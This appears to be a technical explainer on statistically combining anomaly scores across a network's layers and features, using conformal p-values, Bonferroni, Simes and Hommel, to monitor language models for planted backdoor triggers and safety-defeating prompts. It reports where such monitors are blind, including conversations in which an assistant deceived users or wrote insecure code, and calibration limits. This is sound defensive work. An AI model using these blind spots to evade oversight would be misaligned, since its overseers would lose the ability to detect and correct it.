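# Combining anomaly evidence across layers and features with calibrated error guarantees

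## What is being tested when many detectors read one model's activations?

Anomaly detection on activations checks, while a neural network is running, whether an input differs from the inputs its operators regard as normal. A monitor inspects the network's intermediate values rather than the text or label it outputs. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers given photographs of things that were absent from their training data. Researchers now also use such methods on language models, to catch hidden triggers planted during training and prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Because a network can be measured in many places, a monitor can produce dozens or thousands of anomaly scores for a single input, which it has to combine into one decision about whether to flag that input. This step requires statistics because operators want to know how often the combined decision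 will flag a normal input.

### Activations, features and scores

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new list, and these numbers are called activations. Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers for every word or word-piece in the text. In models like this, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, so the activations at layer 20 are largely those of layer 19 with something added. A feature is any single measured component of the activations, such as one neuron, one channel of an image network (which responds to one visual pattern across the picture), or a direction that a helper network called a sparse autoencoder has learned to isolate.

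A detector is a fixed function that takes activations and returns one score, with larger scores meaning more unusual. The standard example is the Mahalanobis distance at one layer. The builder collects that layer's activations for a set of normal inputs and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how strongly each pair varies together. A new activation vector x then gets the score

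D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Without Σ⁻¹, this would be ordinary distance from the mean. Including it measures distance in each direction relative to how much normal inputs vary in that direction. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at an ordinary distance of about 2.83 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.05 and 8.94. The second is larger because the two numbers usually rise and fall together on normal inputs and are almost never this far apart.

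Estimating Σ is the hard part, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) handles this by adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, ignore the correlations and use only each number's mean and spread, which they estimate from 200 clean examples. They apply the formula to the change in activations from each layer to the next, which gives one score per layer. A version for classifiers uses a separate mean for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the formula for this version with the sign reversed, a common convention in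 which lower values are more unusual.

One reason to use many detectors is that nobody has found one that is best everywhere. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer properly when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to trusted prompts only, then measured the chance that a random anomalous input scored higher than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). The Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector they tried was effective across all models and tasks.

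The most informative layer also varies with the kind of anomaly. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on four collections of foreign images. The Mahalanobis scores of layers 2, 3 and 5 responded to three of the collections but were of little use on the fourth, house numbers, where layer 4 did better. Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a similar pattern in language models, where safety-defeating prompts showed up in early layers and planted triggers mostly in later ones. An operator who does not know what kind of anomaly to expect therefore has good reason to watch many layers.

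### From a score to an error rate

A detector's raw scores are little help in estimating its error rate. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input would average the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions an ordinary input would sit about 64 units from the mean. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, report typical distances between 50 and 100, while the classifier they combine with this detector produces far smaller numbers. A distance of 71 is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that an operator who sets a threshold by eye cannot tell how often it will flag normal observations by mistake.

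Hypothesis testing supplies the missing link. The null hypothesis for one detector is that the new input's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of normal inputs. To reject the null is to declare the score too extreme for that. Two probabilities then describe the rule:

- the false-alarm rate (statisticians also call it the type I error rate) is the probability of flagging a normal input;
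- the power is the probability of flagging an anomalous one.

The p-value puts every detector on a common scale. For an observed score s it is

p = P(S ≥ s when the input is normal),

where S is the score of a random normal input. If 3% of normal inputs score 71 or more, a score of 71 has a p-value of 0.03. At most a fraction α of normal inputs can have a p-value of α or less, so flagging whenever p ≤ α holds the false-alarm rate to α. This works for any detector, including a worthless one. A detector that returned random numbers would have a false-alarm rate of 5% at α = 0.05, and its power would be 5% as well.

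The probability that an input is normal depends partly on how common anomalies are, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the input has a 3% chance of being normal. Magesh and colleagues stress that a large p-value is not evidence that the input is normal, because the detector may be measuring the wrong thing. They also note that no theorem can guarantee power without some knowledge of the anomalies, so guarantees in this field cover false alarms, while claims about power rely on experiments. The definition above also assumes that we know the distribution of normal scores, which we never do. The usual substitute is the conformal p-value, which ranks the new score among those of held-out normal inputs.

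### What 32 thresholds do together

Each of the 32 layers now has its own detector and p-value. The global null is the hypothesis that all 32 null hypotheses are true, as they are when the input is normal. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) describes several detectors testing one hypothesis, that the input comes from the training distribution. Magesh and colleagues instead give each score its own null and flag the input if any null is rejected. Both descriptions lead to the same calculation for false alarms.

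All 32 nulls are true for a normal input, but they can also be true for an abnormal one. For example, two layers whose scores usually rise and fall together might move in opposite directions while each score stays within its usual range. A rule that checks the p-values one at a time will miss this.

Suppose the operator tests every layer at 5% and flags the input if any layer rejects. With K layers, each tested at level α, and independent scores, the probability of at least one false rejection is

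1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

A monitor with one detector on each of 32 layers flags an input when any detector does. If each detector has a 5% false alarm rate and the detectors are independent, the monitor flags 1 − 0.95³² = 81% of normal inputs.

Without independence, the combined false alarm rate can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The average number of false rejections per normal input is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 regardless of dependence, which only affects how those rejections are distributed across inputs. If all 32 layers reject exactly the same inputs, the monitor flags 5% of normal inputs. If the rejections are spread evenly, one or two layers can reject each normal input, and the monitor then flags every input. In general, the combined rate is at least α and at most the smaller of Kα and 1.

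In real models, neighbouring layers share an input and a residual stream, so they are likely to err together. This pulls the rate below the upper limit of 81%, by an amount that varies with the model and the detector. The amount depends on how often detectors raise a false alarm on the same normal input. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the Mahalanobis detector and another detector on the same activations, but that correlation compares how well the two detectors performed across datasets and layers and doesn't measure their shared false alarms.

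The problem grows when each feature is tested separately. Testing each of the 4,096 numbers in all 32 layers requires 131,072 tests. If each test has a 5% false rejection rate, a normal input would cause about 6,550 false rejections on average.

### Detectors, batches and repeated looks

Statisticians call this problem multiplicity, and it arises from testing many inputs as well as from using many detectors. A monitor with a single detector makes 10,000 decisions when it screens 10,000 inputs. If ten of those inputs are anomalous, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the power is 90%, the monitor raises about 500 false flags and 9 correct ones. About 98% of the flags that reviewers check are then false, even though the false-alarm rate per input is still 5%.

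Checking repeatedly over time also adds tests. A monitor that re-examines a harmless conversation after each of 20 messages, with a 5% false-alarm rate per check, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time if the checks were independent.

These situations differ in what counts as an error. When detectors at many layers read one input, their results lead to one decision, and the error is a false alarm on that input. A batch of inputs requires many decisions, and the operator may tolerate some false flags if most flags are worth investigating. In a running conversation, the alarm can come at any moment, so a useful guarantee has to cover the whole conversation. Real monitors often face all of these situations at once, and correcting for the number of layers does not correct for the number of inputs or the number of times the monitor checks a conversation.

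Two error measures cover most cases. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) uses R for the number of null hypotheses a procedure rejects and V for the number it rejects wrongly. The family-wise error rate is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of making any false rejection. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to 0 when R = 0. A procedure that always made 20 rejections, exactly one of them false, would have a family-wise error rate of 100% and an FDR of 5%.

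The false discovery rate (FDR) and the family-wise error rate are equal when every null hypothesis is true. Every rejection is then false, so V = R, and V/R is 1 if anything is rejected and 0 otherwise. The expected value of V/R, which is the FDR, is therefore the probability of at least one false rejection, which is the family-wise error rate. If some nulls are false, V/R can be below 1 even when V is at least 1, so the FDR can be smaller than the family-wise error rate but never larger.

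On a normal input, all the layers' nulls are true, so the FDR over layers, the family-wise error rate over layers and the false-alarm rate for the input are equal. A method designed to control the FDR, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, can therefore control false alarms on single inputs, provided its conditions hold. Magesh and colleagues built their image monitor on this equality, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applied the same framework to scores from language models.

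The identity does not show which layers are anomalous. On an anomalous input, the null may be true for some layers and false for others, and the FDR is then the expected share of flagged layers whose null is true. The identity also does not extend a guarantee about layers to a batch of inputs. An FDR of 5% across inputs means that about one flag in twenty is false on average, but a false-alarm rate of 5% does not limit the share of false flags in this way, as the batch of 10,000 showed.

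### When the largest p-value decides

So far, an input has counted as normal when every detector's null holds, so one sufficiently small p-value, after a suitable correction, is enough to reject normality. Some monitors instead need to treat an input as normal if it fits at least one of several classes or sources. For example, an image classifier with ten classes has ten kinds of normal input, and a picture of a cat is normal even though it looks nothing like a truck. A language model's ordinary traffic might likewise mix English conversation with computer code.

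Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) worked out this case for image classifiers in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*. They compute one p-value per class and flag the input only if the largest is at most α. If the input belongs to some class, the largest p-value can be at most α only when the p-value for that class is also at most α, which happens with probability at most α. This bound holds for any number of classes and any dependence between their p-values. In *Intersection-Union Tests*, Berger (2016) recommends the general method for any null conveniently expressed as a union of sets.

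The same three numbers can therefore lead to different decisions. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.40. If they belong to three classes, the input fits the third class well and passes. If they belong to three layers, the 0.001 is evidence of an anomaly, and the 0.40 does not cancel it. If we confused the two forms and took the smallest p-value over classes, we would flag nearly every cat because it fits the truck class poorly. If we took the largest over layers, false alarms would stay at or below α, but the monitor would miss any anomaly that leaves even one layer undisturbed.

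The forms can also be nested. Haroush and colleagues first combine evidence over channels and layers within each class, then take the largest p-value over classes. Testing only the class that the network predicts weakens the guarantee, because the prediction may be wrong. Their bound on the false-alarm rate then becomes α times the probability of a correct prediction, plus the probability of an incorrect one. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate could rise to 9.75%.

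### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In both forms, a rejection means that the input is unlike the calibration data (the held-out normal inputs that define what counts as usual), not that it is harmful. For example, Feng and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe. They set the threshold so that the combination flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then ran it on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The combination flagged 98.4% of these and the guard model alone flagged none, so the Mahalanobis score was responsible.

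This was a success as a test of the null hypothesis, since the Swahili conversations did come from a different distribution, but it was nearly useless as a safety alarm on that traffic. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data behind the Mahalanobis detector cut the figure to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught 44.8% of misbehaving conversations. The fix needed little data, but somebody first had to know that the Swahili traffic was harmless.

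Harmful inputs can also look ordinary. The same combination caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, and 2.7% of those in which it deceived the user about missing tools. Li and colleagues trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the normal images little better than chance (0.537), because training had never required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

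## What does a conformal p-value guarantee, and how much calibration data does it take?

A conformal p-value uses a sample of normal scores in place of their unknown distribution. The operator runs n normal inputs through the network and the detector, keeps their scores as the calibration set, and gives a new input with score s the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

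The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so it applies to both a Mahalanobis distance at layer 20 and a language model's numerical rating of how suspicious an email looks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses it on ratings of this kind.

Suppose ten calibration inputs score 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 61, 64, 66, 70 and 75. A new input that scores 71 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/11, or 0.18. A score of 68 gives 3/11, or 0.27. Scores of 90 and 900 both give 1/11, or 0.09, because the p-value depends only on how the new score ranks against the calibration scores.

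### The rank argument

The proof that this p-value is valid assumes exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a list of random values exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they are not independent. For a monitor, the assumption means that if somebody shuffled the score of a new normal input in with the calibration scores, nobody could pick it out better than by chance. This assumption can fail when deployed traffic differs from the calibration data.

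Assume first that no two scores are equal. Sort all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest and let R be the place of the new one. Under exchangeability the new score is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 places. Exactly R − 1 calibration scores lie above it, so p = R/(n + 1), and

P(p ≤ α) = P(R ≤ α(n + 1)) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the ten scores above and α = 20%, the monitor flags an input that comes first or second out of eleven, which happens to 18.2% of normal inputs. With n = 199 and α = 5% the rate is 10/200, exactly 5%. Rounding never costs more than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the bound is tight for any reasonably large calibration set.

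The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outranked the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the monitor would flag it at any significance level. But one in n + 1 normal inputs outranks the whole set by chance. So without the 1, a monitor with ten calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag about 9% of normal inputs.

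Ties can only make the p-value larger. If every tie were broken at random, the new score's rank R would again be uniform, and R/(n + 1) could not exceed p, because the formula for p treats every tied calibration score as if it ranked above the new one. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α, but ties can push it far below, which also reduces power.

Bista and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked two older language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. With 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the GPT-4o monitor flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56.4% of phishing and spam. The next looser threshold caught 88.7% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails.

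One remedy is to break ties at random. If G calibration scores exceed the new one and E equal it, the randomized p-value is (G + U(E + 1))/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. This raised the share caught to 80.0%, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number, so the monitor might block an email on one run and let the same email through on the next.

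Distances computed from activations rarely tie. The values of sparse autoencoder features often tie, because most features are exactly zero on most inputs, but these ties do little harm. If a feature is zero on 990 of 1,000 calibration inputs, a new input gets p = 1 if the feature is zero and at most 11/1,001 if it is active.

### Why the detector must be frozen first

The proof requires the same fixed function to score the calibration inputs and the new one, but a detector built from the calibration inputs treats them differently from the new input. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a model usually fits its training data too closely, so a new input tends to score higher than the training inputs, even when both come from the same distribution.

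Reusing the fitting data for calibration can make a Mahalanobis detector flag almost every normal input. Suppose the builder estimates the mean and covariance of 4,096 activations from 10,000 normal inputs, then calibrates on the same inputs. Their average squared distance is almost exactly 4,096, whatever their distribution, so a typical distance is 64. If the activations are Gaussian, a new normal input has an expected squared distance of about 4,096 × 9,999/5,902 ≈ 6,940, and a typical distance of 83. The distances vary by only a percent or two around these values, so almost every new normal input would score higher than all 10,000 calibration inputs and receive p = 1/10,001. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix should narrow the gap, but the proof of the conformal guarantee still would not apply.

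Randomly splitting one pool of normal inputs into a part for building the score and a part for calibrating it avoids the problem. Building includes every choice that shapes the score, such as which layer to read. In *SCOPE*, a system that rejects requests outside a language model's intended service, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted their detectors on 70% of the normal data, calibrated on 10% and tested on the remaining 20%. They picked the layer with separate development data and fixed it before looking at the test stream. On a stream of ordinary inputs, five very different kinds of score all flagged between 5% and 6% on average, an agreement that the rank argument predicts.

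The frozen function also includes the network whose activations the detector uses. Bista and colleagues advise operators to score a fresh calibration set after any change to the model or the prompt. Text from the network's training data is also a doubtful choice for calibration, because the network may process text it has memorized differently from text it has never seen.

Splitting the data is wasteful when normal examples are scarce, and some methods use each example for both fitting and calibration. Full conformal prediction refits the detector for every new input, with that input included. This treats all n + 1 inputs alike, so the proof holds again, but it takes much more computation. The Python package of Hennhöfer and colleagues also offers cross-conformal calibration, which divides the data into folds and scores each fold with a detector fitted on the others. They caution that the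 guarantees of such methods vary and do not match the exact guarantee of a simple split.

### One calibration set, one error rate

The probability in the rank argument covers two random draws, the calibration set and the new input. The guarantee is therefore marginal, meaning that the false-alarm rate is at most α when averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. But an operator draws only one set and may use it on millions of inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) compares this to many researchers who each collect their own data. The guarantee holds for the group on average, but the false-alarm rate of a researcher with an unlucky set can exceed α.

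We can calculate exactly how the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. Let a = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. The monitor flags a new input when p ≤ α, which happens when at most a − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. This is equivalent to the new score exceeding the a-th largest calibration score. That calibration score is a fixed threshold once calibration is over, and the true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal inputs that score above it.

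Now replace each calibration score by the share of normal inputs that score higher. If the scores are continuous and the calibration inputs are independent draws, these shares are n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The true false-alarm rate is the a-th smallest of them, and a standard result gives its distribution:

true false-alarm rate ~ Beta(a, n + 1 − a).

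The mean of this distribution is a/(n + 1), which is the marginal guarantee. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean. An operator can use the tail of the Beta distribution to calculate how often a calibration set will produce too high a false-alarm rate.

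| Level α | Calibration inputs n | Law of the true rate | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 199 | Beta(10, 190) | 1.5 points | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| 5% | 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 1% | 199 | Beta(2, 198) | 0.7 points | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 1% | 999 | Beta(10, 990) | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.6% |

At α = 5%, the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% for 46% of calibration sets of size 199 and 48% of those of size 999. A larger set makes the excess smaller but not less likely. The rate exceeds 7% for about one set in ten at n = 199 and about one in 250 at n = 999.

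Smaller values of α need more calibration data. The spread relative to α is roughly 1/√(nα), so with 999 calibration inputs it is about 14% of the target at α = 5% and 31% at α = 1%. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a monitor set to 1% quite possibly has a true rate above 1.5%. This matters a lot for a monitor with many detectors, because dividing α among them gives each one a very small level.

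Bista and colleagues measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets by drawing smaller sets from their 2,000 legitimate emails, with a fine-tuned BERT classifier as the scorer and a target of 1%. The rate averaged 0.6% at every size, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for sets of 100, 0.3 for 500 and 0.2 for 1,000. They report a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000 because there is only one way to draw all the emails. Under the Beta law, it would be about 0.2 points for fresh sets of that size. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, which is reasonable for a single detector with a 1% target.

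Testing on held-out normal inputs adds more sampling noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of errors on a finite test set follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. With 999 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and α = 5%, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. A measured rate of 6.5% is therefore not strong evidence that anything is broken.

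The Beta law needs more than exchangeability. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives it from ranks and assumes only that the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, which seems too weak. If we shuffle a fixed list of n + 1 different scores and use the first n for calibration, the rank argument holds. But the calibration set determines the last score, so the chance of a false alarm given that set is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume independent draws from one distribution.

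The marginal guarantee also averages over kinds of input. If 90% of normal traffic is English prose with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and 10% is computer code with a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is still the guaranteed 1%, but the rate for code is eleven times the rate for prose. Calibrating the two kinds separately fixes this if the operator can tell them apart and has enough examples of each.

### The price of a guarantee for the set in use

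A calibration-conditional guarantee bounds the error rate for the specific calibration set in use. Since any set might be unrepresentative by chance, the bound can only hold with some stated confidence 1 − δ.

An operator who will use a single threshold can calculate the correction directly from the Beta law. Angelopoulos and colleagues run the ordinary procedure at a stricter nominal level α′, chosen so that only a fraction δ of calibration sets give a true rate above α. With α = δ = 5% and 999 calibration inputs, α′ is 3.9%, and the threshold moves from the 50th largest calibration score to the 39th. With 199 inputs, α′ is 2.5%, and the threshold moves from the 10th largest score to the 5th.

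Rules that combine several p-values may use many different cutoffs, so correcting for one cutoff is not enough. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid at all cutoffs at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the chance that a normal input gets a p-value of t or less is at most t for every t between 0 and 1.

Their construction uses the same uniform numbers as before. Let U₍ᵢ₎ be the true share of normal inputs that score above the i-th largest calibration score. These shares are unknown, but we know the joint distribution of n sorted uniform numbers, so we can find constants b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability 1 − δ, every U₍ᵢ₎ is below its bᵢ. A new input whose ordinary conformal p-value is i/(n + 1) scores above the i-th largest calibration score, so its true p-value is at most U₍ᵢ₎. The adjusted method reports bᵢ for this input.

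Many sequences of constants qualify, and they differ in where they are tight. The best-known bound on an empirical distribution, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10% that amount is about 0.04, which ruins any p-value small enough to be interesting. Bates and colleagues use a generalized Simes inequality that is tight for small p-values and gives up on large ones. It turns 0.025 into 0.0377, and the smallest possible value from 0.001 into 0.0046, in general about 2 log(1/δ)/n. (Logarithms here are natural.)

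The Simes version, in the form they recommend, makes a 5% test act like an ordinary test at 3.75% or less, even with unlimited calibration data. They therefore offer a second version, with constants set by simulation, that approaches the full 5% as n grows.

On real data, the adjustment's effect on power varied widely between datasets. Bates and colleagues searched batches of inputs for outliers with a false discovery rate target of 20%, using the simulated constants and δ = 10%. The adjustment lowered the average share of outliers found from 98.1% to 98.0% on spacecraft data, from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud, and from 41.7% to 9.6% on handwritten digits. On the digits, it also lowered the false discovery rate at the 90th percentile of calibration sets from 26.6% to 17.3%. The adjustment reduces power only slightly when anomalies lie far outside the normal range but much more when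 they lie near its edge, so it most affects monitors for subtle anomalies.

If each layer's adjusted p-values are valid with probability 1 − δ, the p-values at all 32 layers are valid together with probability at least 1 − 32δ. An operator who wants 90% confidence across all layers can therefore set δ to 0.1/32 at each layer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* gives the same type of guarantee for the combined decision. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate of its merged test is at most α with probability 1 − δ.

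### The smallest set that can support a promise

How few normal inputs can support a calibration-conditional guarantee at all? The strictest threshold that a calibration set offers is its largest score. The true false-alarm rate at that threshold exceeds α only if all n calibration inputs missed the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ gives

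n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the answer is 59. With δ still at 5%, the answer is 299 for α = 1% and 2,995 for α = 0.1%.

The marginal guarantee is much less demanding. With 19 calibration inputs, flagging only inputs that have higher anomaly scores than all 19 gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, averaged over calibration sets. The true rate is above 5% for 38% (0.95¹⁹) of calibration sets of this size.

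This formula, which statisticians call Wilks' formula, is older than conformal prediction. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) uses it to bound contamination levels from a few dozen measurements. Nuclear safety analysts run a reactor simulation 59 times and take the worst result as a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) tests how stable that limit is. The first simulated sample of 59 had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples had a larger maximum.

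A monitor calibrated on 59 inputs has the same instability and is also stricter than necessary. Its true false-alarm rate averages 1/60, or 1.7%, although the operator would accept 5%, so it loses power. Using a lower-ranked calibration score as the threshold recovers some of that power but takes more data. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) approximates the number of inputs needed as n ≈ ¼ χ² (1 + q)/(1 − q) + ½(k − 1), where q = 1 − α, k is the rank of the threshold counted from the top, and χ² is the upper δ point of a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This gives 59 inputs if the threshold is the largest score and 93 if it is the second largest. With 999 inputs, the threshold can be the 39th largest score, and the average false-alarm rate is then 3.9%.

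### The resolution floor

No conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the input. For one detector this hardly matters, since 99 calibration inputs are enough for a test at 1%. With K detectors, the simplest way to keep the combined false-alarm rate at α is to test each at α/K, the Bonferroni correction. A detector can then reject only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α/K, which requires

n + 1 ≥ K/α.

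Testing 32 layers at an overall α of 1% requires 3,199 normal calibration inputs. Testing a sparse autoencoder's 16,384 features one by one, at the same overall level, requires about 1.6 million. The same inputs can calibrate every detector, since each detector scores every input, but they must all be normal and separate from the data used to build the detectors.

A monitor can't flag anything if its threshold is below the smallest p-value its calibration set can produce. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so a monitor that tests each of 32 layers at a threshold of 0.0003 never raises an alarm. Testing it on normal traffic wouldn't reveal the problem, because the false-alarm rate would be zero. The lowest overall level that 1,000 inputs can support for 32 layers is 32/1,001, or 3.2%.

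A monitor that barely meets the minimum calibration size is fragile. With exactly 3,199 calibration inputs, a layer rejects only when the new score exceeds every calibration score at that layer. If a single anomalous input has slipped into the calibration set and scores high at all 32 layers, a new input can raise an alarm only by scoring higher than that input at some layer.

The floor covers only the marginal guarantee. At the floor, each layer's threshold is its largest calibration score, so the Wilks formula applies with α/32 in place of α. To be 95% confident that all 32 thresholds meet their α/32 share, an operator can also replace δ with 0.05/32. This gives 20,674 normal inputs, more than six times the floor. That number is sufficient but may be more than necessary, because the layers' errors can partly offset one another.

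A better detector cannot lower the floor, because the p-value uses only ranks. Bates and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for making so few assumptions, and they warn that conformal p-values may have less power than methods based on a full probability model when anomalies are strong but rare. Hennhöfer and colleagues include an option that fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and computes the p-value from the curve's tail. This option can produce arbitrarily small p-values from a few hundred inputs, but those values depend on the curve's shape beyond the largest calibration score, and the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies to them.

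## Which ways of merging p-values hold when the layers depend on each other?

A merging rule combines the K p-values for one input into a single p-value. If that p-value is valid, flagging the input whenever it is at most α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. Some rules give a valid p-value however the K p-values are related. Others require them to be independent or related in a particular way, conditions an operator can rarely check.

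Layers tend to raise false alarms together because they share an input and a residual stream, so a normal prompt with odd formatting may score high at many of them. They usually also share a calibration set. If that set contains few oddly formatted prompts, the thresholds will be too low at every layer that reacts to formatting. Calibrating each of the K layers on a separate set of prompts would remove this last source of dependence, but it would take K times as much data, and the layers would still share an input and a residual stream.

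Dependence can also be negative. If one sparse autoencoder feature responds to recipes and another to computer code, a high score on one tends to come with a low score on the other.

### Bonferroni and the union bound

The Bonferroni rule flags an input if any of its K p-values is at most α/K. Its proof needs only the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. For a normal input,

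P(some pₖ ≤ α/K) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ α/K) + … + P(p_K ≤ α/K) ≤ K × α/K = α.

This argument holds however the layers are related. The merged p-value is K times the smallest p-value, capped at 1. The shares need not be equal. An operator who trusts layer 20 most could test it at 2% and divide the other 3% among the remaining layers, as long as the operator fixes the division before any input arrives.

How much power the rule loses does depend on the dependence between layers. With 32 layers and α = 5%, each layer is tested at 0.156%. If the layers are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 4.9%, close to the allowed 5%. If all 32 layers give the same p-value, the combined rate is only 0.156%, and a threshold 32 times higher would still have met the 5% limit.

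*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures this loss for several rules. It divides the threshold that is valid under a known dependence by the threshold that is valid under any dependence, and calls the ratio the "price for validity". For Bonferroni with 50 p-values at the 1% level, the ratio is 1.005 if the p-values are independent and 50 if they are identical. Bonferroni also needs the most calibration data, because p-values computed from n calibration points cannot go below 1/(n + 1).

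### Simes and Hommel

The Simes rule uses all the p-values, whereas Bonferroni uses only the smallest. It sorts them from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎, and flags the input if p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/K for at least one k. The merged p-value is the smallest value of K p₍ₖ₎/k over all k from 1 to K. The value at k = 1 is the Bonferroni p-value, so the Simes p-value is never larger.

With two layers, the rule flags an input if either p-value is at most α/2 or if both are at most α. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the probability that both are at most α is α². The probability that one is at most α/2 and the other exceeds α is 2 × (α/2) × (1 − α) = α − α². These two cases cover every flag and do not overlap, so the false-alarm rate is their sum, which is exactly α. The rate is also α if the two p-values are identical.

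Now suppose that whenever one p-value is at most α/2, the other exceeds α, and that either both lie between α/2 and α or neither does. Each p-value is still uniform, but the rule now flags three separate groups of normal inputs, each with probability α/2. The total false-alarm rate is 1.5α, or 7.5% for a nominal 5%.

Hommel's correction holds under any dependence between layers. For K layers, it multiplies the Simes value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.5 for two layers, 2.28 for five and 4.06 for 32. No smaller factor works for all dependence structures. With 32 identical layers, Hommel's correction multiplies the common p-value by 4.06, while Bonferroni's multiplies it by 32.

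Whether an operator can omit the factor depends on the kind of dependence. Chen and colleagues cite Sarkar's proof that Simes is valid for normally distributed test statistics with no negative correlations. In their simulations of 50 and 200 one-sided tests with a common factor, the false-alarm rate of Simes stayed at the nominal 1% for every strength of dependence.

Scores from neighbouring layers may well behave like this, but positive correlations between pairs of layers do not prove it, because the condition concerns the joint distribution of all the scores. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2021) repeats Bradley Efron's warning that such positive dependence is unrealistic in large-scale testing. Dropping the assumption requires a correction factor of 4.06 for 32 layers.

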